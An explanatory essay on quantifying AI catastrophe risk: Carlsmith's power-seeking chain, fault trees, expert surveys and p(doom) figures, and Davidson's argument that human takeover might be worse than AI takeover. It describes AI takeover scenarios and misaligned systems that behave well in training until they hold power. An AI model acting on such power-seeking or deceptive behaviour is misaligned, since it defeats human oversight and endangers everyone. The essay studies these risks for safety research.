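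The calculation is now mainly of historical interest. Someone who thinks the first premise is already true could replace its 65% with 100% and get an overall probability of 7.9%, but the other values might have to change too. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because researchers might have fifty years to make progress on alignment, and they would have much less time if powerful AI arrived this decade.

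### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low and partly blames the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. The answer then depends mostly on the number of steps. Three steps at 50% give 12.5%, and six give 1.6%.

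Soares's own estimates show a milder form of this effect. His quick guesses for a three-premise version of the argument multiply to 77%, while his guesses for all six premises multiply to 69%.

Carlsmith anticipated this objection and included a three-premise version in his report, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match is weak evidence that the method is unbiased, because he already knew the longer version's answer and was trying to be consistent. He admits that the exercise probably does little to remove the bias.

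His better reply is that some claims do require many things to happen. The chance that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them is tiny, and it would be a mistake to treat the combination as one event and give it a substantial probability. Combining steps can therefore hide how many things a conclusion depends on, so a model should have one step for each separate thing that has to happen.

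Soares also points out that survival may need several things to go right. For example, it might require at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. Multiplying illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might not need all three to survive, for example if they had fewer than twenty years but alignment were easy.

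Carlsmith's chain has a similar gap, since someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident even if it didn't look attractive to use. He therefore calls his figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI and suggests adding a percentage point or two. But his premises are closer to being necessary than Soares's three are, since it is hard to imagine AI systems disempowering all of humanity without causing a trillion dollars of damage on the way.

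### When the steps are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities of each step is correct even when the steps influence each other, as long as each probability is estimated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith's estimates are meant to be conditional in this way, but people may not adjust their estimates enough when they make that assumption.

As an invented example, take five steps that each have a 60% chance, and suppose they share a cause, which is how well governments and companies handle AI. There is a 50% chance that they handle it well, in which case each step has only a 30% chance of happening. If they handle it badly, each step has a 90% chance. The average for each step is still 60%, but the chance of all five is

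0.5 × 0.3⁵ + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 30%

Each step that happens is evidence that institutions are handling AI badly, which makes the next step more likely. The correct probabilities for the five steps, each conditional on the ones before it, are about 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%. These multiply to about 30%, almost four times the 7.8% that comes from treating the steps as independent and using 60% for each, even though 60% is the right probability for any single step considered alone.

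Soares's second complaint is that the probabilities of the later steps should be much closer to 100%. If the first few steps towards disaster have already happened, something is probably pushing events that way.

Carlsmith largely agrees, and suggests making the shared cause a premise. In the example, the first question would then be whether institutions handle AI well. He mentions rapid AI progress and general incompetence as possible shared causes. He was also considering a higher probability for the fifth premise, because a future with a trillion dollars of damage may already be close to full disempowerment. But he doesn't think everything is linked, since the difficulty of alignment, for example, seems to have little to do with how well society responds.

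Links between causes can lower the total as well as raise it. In the earlier example, if the 4% and 3% pathways occurred only in futures where the 5% pathway did too, the total would be 5% instead of 11.5%. One factor can also raise the risk in one part of a model and lower it in another. Barrett and Baum note that a self-improving AI built sooner might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but people would have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe.

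Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook these links between uncertain quantities. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, say that most current models assume the quantities are independent and that this is rarely justified. Modelers assume independence partly because accounting for the links takes a lot of work. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be linked, and one with ten has 45.

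A Bayesian network can represent the links between events directly. It has arrows from causes to effects and gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) favours such networks over fault trees, partly because they can express a range of plausible values and don't need a record of past catastrophes. But they need many estimates. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and without past cases most of these have to come from expert judgement.

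### Pathways without probabilities

Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps routes to disaster without estimating how likely they are. It describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** does anyone mean to cause harm?
- **Competency:** does the AI succeed at something people don't want, or fail at something they do want?
- **Entity:** does the risk come from people, AI or both?
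- **Polarity:** does it come from a single agent or from several interacting?
- **Linearity:** does one step lead directly to the next, or are there feedback loops and cascades?
- **Reach:** does the harm mostly affect those involved, or does it spill over to others?
- **Order:** is the harm a direct effect of AI or a consequence of some earlier effect?

Chin then describes a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, an event that releases it, and the consequence:

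| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | AI that can help with such weapons | Someone releases a harmful agent | Mass injury and death |
| Cyberattack | AI that is good at hacking | Someone, or the AI itself, attacks | Damage to essential services, or conflict |
| Sudden loss of control | Superintelligent AI | It makes biological weapons and builds drones | Human extinction |
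| Gradual loss of control | AI with general abilities | AI replaces human workers | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental damage | Data centres that use a lot of energy | Use of high-carbon energy grows | Environmental harm |
| International conflict | Tension between countries | Almost anything could trigger it | War |

The dimensions help show which kind of model suits a risk. Chin classes sudden loss of control as linear, so a fault tree is a reasonable way to analyse it. Gradual loss of control involves many agents and feedback loops, which a simple tree doesn't represent well. The best places to intervene in a sudden loss of control are mostly before anyone finishes building the AI. In a gradual one, people mostly have to manage how the economy uses AI, because the general abilities that create the risk also make AI useful.

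Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective, and some of the labels are questionable. For example, the harm from a biological attack counts as falling mostly on those involved, although most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the AI or the attackers.

### What would a model of concentrated power need?

None of these models gives a probability for human takeover. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. In Barrett and Baum's tree, a rogue developer or a misguided government can make the AI's goals unsafe, but the catastrophe comes from a superintelligence that has taken control. Chin mentions AI surveillance by authoritarian regimes only briefly, as something similar to an attack with weapons. A low estimate from Carlsmith's chain therefore can't be used to judge how likely a human dictatorship is.

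A fault tree for human takeover could start with an "or" gate that joins several routes, such as the ones Torges estimates. Each route would need an "and" gate, because it succeeds only if someone tries to seize power, their AI obeys them, people at home and rival countries fail to stop them, and the new regime lasts.

The political steps are hard to model like parts of a machine because people act on what they expect others to do. An army officer, for example, may give up resisting because nobody else seems likely to resist. Chin uses the 1973 military coup in Chile as a historical parallel for sudden loss of control to AI, and it is an even closer parallel for human takeover. President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote from 36% to 44% only six months earlier, but the armed forces still turned against him. A model would need to include what soldiers and officials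 expect one another to do, as well as how many people support each side.

Plotters can also choose when to strike. Suppose a coup would have a 35% chance of success half the time, when conditions favour it, and a 5% chance the rest of the time, for an average of 20%. If plotters strike half the time at random, the chance of a successful coup is 10%. If they strike only when conditions favour them, they still strike half the time, but the chance rises to 17.5%. Defenders who understood this would be most alert at those times, which could lower the figure. Multiplying the average chance of an attempt by the average chance of success ignores how both sides respond to conditions.

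Past coups provide some evidence about these steps, whereas there are no past AI takeovers to study. But a modeller who relied on the historical success rate of coups would be assuming that plotters still need soldiers, when AI might replace them.

Feedback is another problem, because a standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop. To show wealth and political influence reinforcing each other, the modeller can include both again for each year, so that wealth in 2028 affects influence in 2029, which affects wealth in 2030. This makes the model much larger, and each new link needs an estimate.

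Jackson and colleagues mention an alternative, agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many actors who follow rules and respond to one another. One simulated company might hide its best AI while a rival investigates and a government decides whether to step in. Thousands of runs could show which responses tend to stop a takeover. The runs would give a believable probability only if the rules matched how real leaders behave, and the role-played games described earlier are too few and too artificial to establish that.

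Publishing an estimate could change the probability. If a government read that an AI company had a 10% chance of seizing power, it might require independent audits, making the company less dangerous. It might instead take over the company and give the country's president control of the strongest AI.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, because the same safeguard may help most in all of them even if their estimates of the total risk differ. For human takeover, one model could assume that officers decide for themselves whether to obey, and another that they copy each other. If audits for secret loyalties reduced the risk more than other safeguards in both models, that would be a good reason to fund them, whether the total risk was 5% or 25%.

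## Which outcomes do experts consider most likely?

Several research teams have surveyed experts about AI catastrophes. They usually ask about one outcome, or combine extinction and loss of control in one question, so the answers don't show whether experts expect AI systems or people to take over. Two studies compare several dangers, but neither has a separate category for rule by a few people. One dates from August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and the other came out in June 2026.

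### The survey of 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause:

- **Superintelligence:** a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **Influence-seeking systems:** many AI systems that want influence fail catastrophically, as in the second part of Christiano's essay.
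- **Easily measured goals:** AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what people care about, as in the first part of that essay.
- **War:** people fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI.
- **Misuse:** people deliberately misuse AI, outside a war of that kind.

A sixth option, covering every other scenario, had the highest median, 20%, while the five named scenarios had medians of 10% to 12.5%. These figures add up to less than 100% because a median is barely affected by the few people who strongly favour a scenario. If three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, all three scenarios have a median of 10%. For the same reason, the three scenarios about misaligned AI had a combined median of 50%, even though their separate medians add up to 37.5% at most.

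The respondents disagreed widely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

The survey would have counted a dictator who deliberately used AI to seize permanent power as misuse, together with anyone who used AI to cause a fatal pandemic. If the dictator won power in a war that AI had made catastrophic, it would have counted that as war. Power that became concentrated without anyone planning it would probably have come under "other". The survey therefore gives no separate figure for human takeover. Its figure for misuse is a share of the total risk, so someone who gave a 10% chance to an existential catastrophe from AI, and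 attributed 12.5% of that to misuse, would have given all forms of misuse together a 1.25% chance.

Since entering the field, 69% of the respondents had lowered their estimate for the oldest scenario, a single hostile superintelligence. Some of them may have found it just as plausible as before but come to expect another disaster first.

### The Delphi study of 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts answered anonymously, saw one another's answers and reasons, and could then change their own answers. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions, and 214 completed every round.

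The study covered 24 risks, and experts rated the severity of only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy. Under the definitions in MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were to go by the most severe type of harm.

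Experts estimated the chance of catastrophe under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, while in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average estimate for the risks closest to the outcomes compared here, with 95% intervals where available.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
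|---|---|---|
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as an AI race | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The figure of about 17% comes from adding the eight percentage points that mitigation removed to the 9% that remained.

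These results don't show that experts consider concentrated power more likely than misaligned AI. The difference is about one percentage point, and the interval for power centralisation is nearly 13 points wide. The groups of raters also differed, with 80 participants claiming expertise in power centralisation and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it.

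The categories are a bigger problem than the sampling. "Power centralisation" covers both a permanent dictatorship and a few companies taking most of the profits from AI while elections go on as before. An expert who gave it 18% might have been thinking mainly of inequality. Inequality and unemployment also have their own category, for which the estimated chance of catastrophe was still 11% with mitigation. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a malfunction, so it could include parts of both a human takeover and an AI takeover.

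Because the categories overlap, their probabilities can't be added. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but if they all occurred in the same futures, it could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts to estimate this combined chance, and they warn against assuming it is high, since catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

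With mitigation, the average figure for power centralisation fell by seven points, slightly less than the figure for AI pursuing its own goals. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The averages support this claim only weakly. Each expert also had to decide what pragmatic mitigation meant, and one who pictured safety testing would have had little reason to expect it to make power less concentrated.

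Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that a study by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons abilities, or doing enough harm to kill millions of people, at about one in five. The chance of millions of deaths must be lower than the study's figures, because a $100 billion loss with no deaths also counted as a catastrophe. A loss that large is not remote, since Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. The five risks in the headline are those with the highest average severity, not the highest chance of catastrophe. The list includes false information, with a 12.8% chance, but leaves out AI pursuing its own goals, at about 17%.

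Another question in the study avoids the problem of separate groups, because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities had 21.6%, and AI pursuing its own goals was not among the top five. This is better evidence that the panel took concentrated power seriously, but it doesn't show how likely they thought it was. People can worry about a risk because it would be terrible, because they expect it soon, or because they think others neglect it.

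### Why open questions give a different picture

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted their free-text answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Only 3.4% named existential risk. The answers date from June and July 2024, so they predate more than two years of rapid progress.

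This seems to conflict with a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The 1,321 respondents who estimated the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

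The same researcher could give both answers, putting a 10% chance on extinction but worrying most about fraud because it is certain and already happening. An open question shows what comes to mind first and allows only one main worry. In a closed question, people put a number on something they might never have brought up, and the wording can influence that number. O'Donovan and colleagues object that closed questions treat researchers as if they had special access to the future and hide how uncertain those researchers are. The objection is reasonable, but their own question doesn't measure how likely anyone thinks extinction is.

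The 3.4% for existential risk is small partly because the team sorted answers into narrow categories. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were separate categories. Together with existential risk, they come to at most 10.4%, since one answer could go into as many as three categories. Worries about concentrated power were also split, between power concentration (3.9%), inequality (3.8%), profit-driven development (3.2%) and technology companies (2.1%), which come to at most 13%. Neither total is an estimate of how many people fear a takeover.

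Estimates vary widely between groups. At a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with the AI researchers' 5%. The organisers had adapted the 2023 question by adding a qualification about "unimpeded" AI development, but they think the difference probably also reflects who chose to come. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on such risks, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

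Of the 59 summit attendees, 43 also said the field should put more effort into preventing human takeovers with AI. On average, attendees leaned slightly towards less effort on misaligned AI. This doesn't mean they thought human takeover was more likely, as one attendee explained that their answers were mainly about which problems seemed most neglected. A critic said the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos that argued for this priority. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had determined which memos became most prominent, and that many attendees had thought about the question long before the event.

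In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. This doesn't establish how likely they thought a catastrophe was, because someone could make that judgement if they thought the risk was large or if they would accept very little risk.

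### What newer forecasts add

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced LEAP, a panel that repeatedly makes forecasts about AI. It includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In May and June 2026 the panel considered catastrophes in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's estimates for two possible rates of progress:

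| State of AI in 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The 1% by 2030 isn't directly comparable with the Delphi study's 21.5% because the thresholds differ. The 1% is for the deaths of 10% of the world's population, more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study required a million deaths or a large enough financial loss. LEAP's own forecasts also depend heavily on the threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

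An earlier tournament gave similarly low probabilities for very large disasters. It took place in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with tournaments of this kind, which defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths and produced estimates for 2030 ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%.

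LEAP also asked about authoritarian government. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies would have become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that at least three would have. The panel didn't estimate the chance of a much more extreme outcome, in which a small group gains permanent control of the world. Two newly authoritarian countries would be a serious loss of freedom, but their governments would still face foreign rivals and might later fall. The 25% therefore doesn't show that experts consider human takeover more likely than mass death, for which the estimate was 10%.

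An overall estimate from LEAP also requires the chance of rapid progress. In an earlier LEAP report, the average expert predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that the world most closely resembled the rapid scenario. The report seemed to present this as a 23% chance of the scenario itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* says the institute changed the wording after readers objected. Because the 23% is a predicted share of panel members, multiplying it by the 10% for catastrophe would not give a sound overall estimate.

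The panel may have underestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts gave only 30%. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. This is a reason to pay more attention to the rapid-progress row of the table, though one early success can't settle how good the panel's forecasts are. It also provides little evidence about whether the experts are right about the disasters themselves, on which they have no track record.

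### What people mean by p(doom)

The best-known figures come from individuals. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Sienicki and Sienicki separate these outcomes by using "AI extinction risk" only for the disappearance of biological humans.

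The figures that Axios collected vary widely. Elon Musk has given about 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, gives no percentage but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Sources sometimes report different figures for the same person. Axios lists 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists 50%. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

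Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. This covers misuse by people, organisations and states, as well as AI systems that go wrong by themselves. His figure could therefore include a permanent dictatorship built with AI, which a p(doom) that means only human extinction would exclude. Someone who gives 10% for extinction alone may be more worried about extinction than someone who gives 20% for all these catastrophes combined.

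When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics of AI risk and people concerned about it, it tried to avoid this confusion by defining an existential catastrophe precisely, as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. For example, a collapse would qualify if world output stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. One reader thought this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk they expected from AI, because after a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and whoever was in power would keep some people alive. The definition would also exclude most of the human takeovers and comfortable forms of disempowerment described earlier.

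By this definition, the two groups' forecasts for 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and neither group changed its forecasts much during the project. They were closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. The sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. These effects included extinction, major population declines and very low wellbeing. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI will end badly may therefore be about the timing and severity of the harm.

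### Putting two estimates on the same scale

Conditions can reverse a ranking even when two people agree about definitions. Torges's 23% for human takeover assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve alignment in time. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives and a 60% chance that people solve alignment in time if it does. The chance of both is 48%, and the estimate becomes

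23% × 48% ≈ 11%

Now suppose the same person thinks that if superintelligence arrives and alignment isn't solved, there is a 50% chance of an AI takeover. The chance of superintelligence without solved alignment is 80% × 40%, or 32%, so the chance of an AI takeover is 16%. These inputs are invented, apart from Torges's 23%. The next table changes only the chance of solving alignment:

| Chance of solving alignment, if superintelligence arrives | Human takeover | AI takeover |
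|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11% | 16% |
| 80% | 15% | 8% |

If the chance of solving alignment is 60%, AI takeover is more likely than human takeover. If it is 80%, human takeover is nearly twice as likely as AI takeover, although the conditional estimates of 23% and 50% are the same in both rows. The two are equally likely at about 68%. Two experts could therefore agree on the conditional estimates and still disagree about which takeover is more likely.

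The human takeover column is probably a little too low, because people might also seize power in futures where alignment isn't solved. The table's estimates can't be meaningfully ranked against the Delphi study's 18% for power centralisation and 17% for AI pursuing its own goals. The Delphi estimates stop in 2030 and can count a $100 billion loss, while the table's cover the whole century and require people or AI to take control of the world.

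## Would extinction, AI takeover or rule by a few people be worse?

A less likely catastrophe can deserve more attention if it would be much worse. How bad it would be depends partly on facts, such as how many people would die and how long a regime would last, and partly on which of those facts matter most morally.

### What makes one outcome worse than another

Deaths are the easiest harm to compare. Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. This estimate depends heavily on another guess, that there is an 85% chance the systems would have at least a slight reason to keep people alive. One reader put the chance that they would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, which implies many more deaths.

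History is the closest guide to how bad a human takeover could be. The economist Bryan Caplan discusses the worst regimes of the twentieth century in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge had the highest death rate among them, and three-quarters of its people were still alive after three years. But the Khmer Rouge needed people to grow rice, and a ruler with AI workers might not need human labor.

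Extinction would also prevent every human life that could have followed. But the philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI systems that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own. Whether AI takeover would be bad in the long run therefore depends on whether that civilisation would be worse than one run by people.

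Suffering, freedom and the chance of recovery can also change the ranking. A regime that tortured people might be worse than one that killed them painlessly. Nearly everyone would lose their say in how the world is run under either AI takeover or rule by a few people, so someone who cares mainly about self-government may see little difference between them. A terrible regime that collapsed after fifty years would still leave most of the future open, unlike extinction.

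### How moral views change the order

| What matters most | Extinction | AI takeover with survivors | Rule by a few people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | The worst, since everyone dies | Depends on how many die and how the rest live | Probably the least bad, unless the rulers are exceptionally cruel |
| All future value | Very bad, unless whatever comes after us is valuable | About as bad as extinction by AI, since the same systems shape the future | Depends on what the rulers do with the future |
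| Preventing suffering | Possibly the least bad, if nothing that can suffer remains | Bad if the systems cause or tolerate suffering on a huge scale | Possibly the worst, if the rulers are cruel |

Someone who cares only about people alive today would see a vast difference between an AI takeover that killed everyone and one that spared everyone, but someone who adds up all future value might see almost none. Redwood Research estimates that sparing people would probably use less than a billionth of the AI systems' eventual resources, and the systems would control the rest either way.

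Life extension could change the conclusion in the first row. If AI let people live for thousands of years, people alive today might spend nearly all of that time under the same dictator. Even someone who doesn't care about future generations would then have a strong reason to worry about permanent dictatorship.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a danger of suffering on a far greater scale than anything in history. Cruelty could cause it, and so could threats, if one powerful actor threatened to torture people to make another give in and then carried out the threat. Redwood Research thinks misaligned AI systems are unlikely to want to harm people for its own sake, but notes that threats would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. Indifference might also cause suffering on this scale, if AI systems or human rulers created enormous numbers of digital minds and never checked whether they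 were suffering.

People who care most about preventing suffering don't have to regard extinction as the least bad outcome, because AI systems might kill everyone and then fill space with minds that suffer. In that case, humanity's death would have prevented very little suffering.

Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He quotes the torturer in George Orwell's *1984*, who promises "progress towards more pain". Few people would say the same of an oligarchy that left everyone else comfortable, so "rule by a few" is too broad a category to rank as a whole.

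### Davidson's case against human rulers

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson questions the assumption that a human ruler would want at least some of the things that other people value. The paper is a rough research note that he published to get feedback.

Davidson first compares the average values of people and AI systems. He argues that people fall well short of their own moral standards, partly because evolution favored ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it. Developers can watch an AI system during training much more closely than society can watch a growing child, and they can reward it for being helpful, honest and harmless. Davidson thought the AI models of early 2025 were already kinder, more patient and less selfish than most people.

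But the more relevant comparison is between the AI systems that would seize power and the people who would, because the average person won't take over the world. This could reverse the result. We know much less about the values of future AI systems than about human values, so even if AI systems are better on average, their possible values may vary more and include more terrible ones.

An invented example shows how this works. Score values on a scale where higher is better, and assume that scores follow a bell curve and that anyone who scores below 30 would seize power if they could:

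| | Average score | Spread (standard deviation) | Share below 30 | Average score of those below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 60 | 30 | 16% | 14 |
| People | 50 | 10 | 2% | 26 |

The AI systems are better on average, but those that would take over are worse than the people who would.

Davidson then argues that this correction is too large for AI, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on whether they respect the law and other people's property and freedom. Developers might fail to make an AI system accept limits on its power but still make it care about people. In the example, if only 30% of the correction applied to AI systems, those that took over would have an average score of about 46, compared with 26 for the people.

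Davidson thinks the correction for people should be large, because the kind of person who takes over the world is likely to be self-obsessed, manipulative and callous. Such a person may also be sadistic or want revenge, while an AI system with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. But people often behave ruthlessly as a means to an end, and a ruler who already had total power and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from ruthlessness.

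Davidson also counts competence in favour of AI. An AI system able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it should be less likely than a human ruler to ruin the future through a mistake, such as mishandling a threat from a rival. Davidson acknowledges that this advantage would disappear if the human ruler followed good advice from AI.

The biggest weakness in the argument, which Davidson also raises, is that future AI systems may get much more of their training from tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing software. Those tasks reward efficiency and persistence, not kindness. An AI system shaped mainly by them might fill the future with well-organised projects of no value to anyone. Training might also differ between industries, with an AI counsellor getting far more practice at kindness than an AI engineer. Davidson suggests training coding agents in simulated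 companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how they behaved as well as whether their code worked.

Davidson still leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

### What critics said

When Davidson posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, one reader agreed with much of it but concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that human takeover would probably be better. Several others thought the answer depended on how difficult alignment turns out to be. If alignment is fairly easy, an AI system that takes over may still have mostly decent values, but if it is hard, the system's values are probably bad, and kind behaviour in early models is weak evidence to the contrary.

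An AI takeover would be evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose we initially think alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that AI takes over in 5% of the easy cases and 45% of the hard ones. Then 90% of takeovers happen in the hard cases. Davidson's correction for values may therefore be too small, because a failure to make AI accept limits suggests that other parts of its training failed too.

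Critics also doubted that good behaviour in training shows good values. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify measuring rulers instead. A system seeking power would also have reason to behave well until it had some, so rewarding good behaviour might not distinguish it from a system with good values.

One critic compared the kindness of Anthropic's AI model Claude to a role it plays because of its training and instructions. Another participant replied that someone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. But nobody can observe how a system behaves after it takes over the world, and that situation might differ enough from its training that the system would stop playing the role.

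The evidence on how AI systems treat others is old and limited. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* collected several experiments. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In another game, groups of agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to help one another over successive generations, while groups based on GPT-4o stopped helping altogether. The models had nothing to gain or lose, so these results don't show how an AI system would act with the world at stake.

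**Would a dictator keep people alive?** One participant argued that hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas many goals a misaligned AI might have would lead to extinction. Another replied that no one has ever had enough power to test this, since even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and that a ruler who could replace anyone with AI might kill more than 95% of humanity. The first participant answered that apart from physical needs, most of what people want involves other people, whether they want love or to have everyone cower in fear. The number of survivors might then depend on whether the ruler found AI companions just as satisfying.

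Another argument was that dictators can have terrible plans for the people around them but rarely have strong wishes about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out fairly well, with the worst conditions close to the ruler. A critic replied that many people have ugly beliefs about how everyone ought to live, and that a selfish ruler might use all the matter within reach to stay alive for as long as possible.

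The ranking also depends on which person and which AI system are being compared. Someone who steals a company's AI to seize power is likely to be a worse ruler than a leader who gains control by less violent means. For a person deciding whether to work on alignment, the useful comparison is between a world that narrowly fails to solve it and one that narrowly succeeds. AI systems in the first world would be almost aligned, so they would be more likely to keep some human values than the average misaligned system.

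Davidson gives good reasons to have low expectations of a human dictator. They are less convincing as reasons to prefer AI takeover, because they assume that developers instilled fairly good values in a system that has just escaped their control. He may still be right that a human dictator is more likely to be cruel, which matters most to people whose priority is preventing suffering. On that view, an AI system that cared about nothing human could be less dangerous than a vengeful person.

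### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

One commenter thought that all but the worst human takeovers would be easier to recover from than most AI takeovers, because a human ruler can die, have a change of heart or care about other people. Davidson replied that such a ruler would ask a superintelligent AI how to stay in power.

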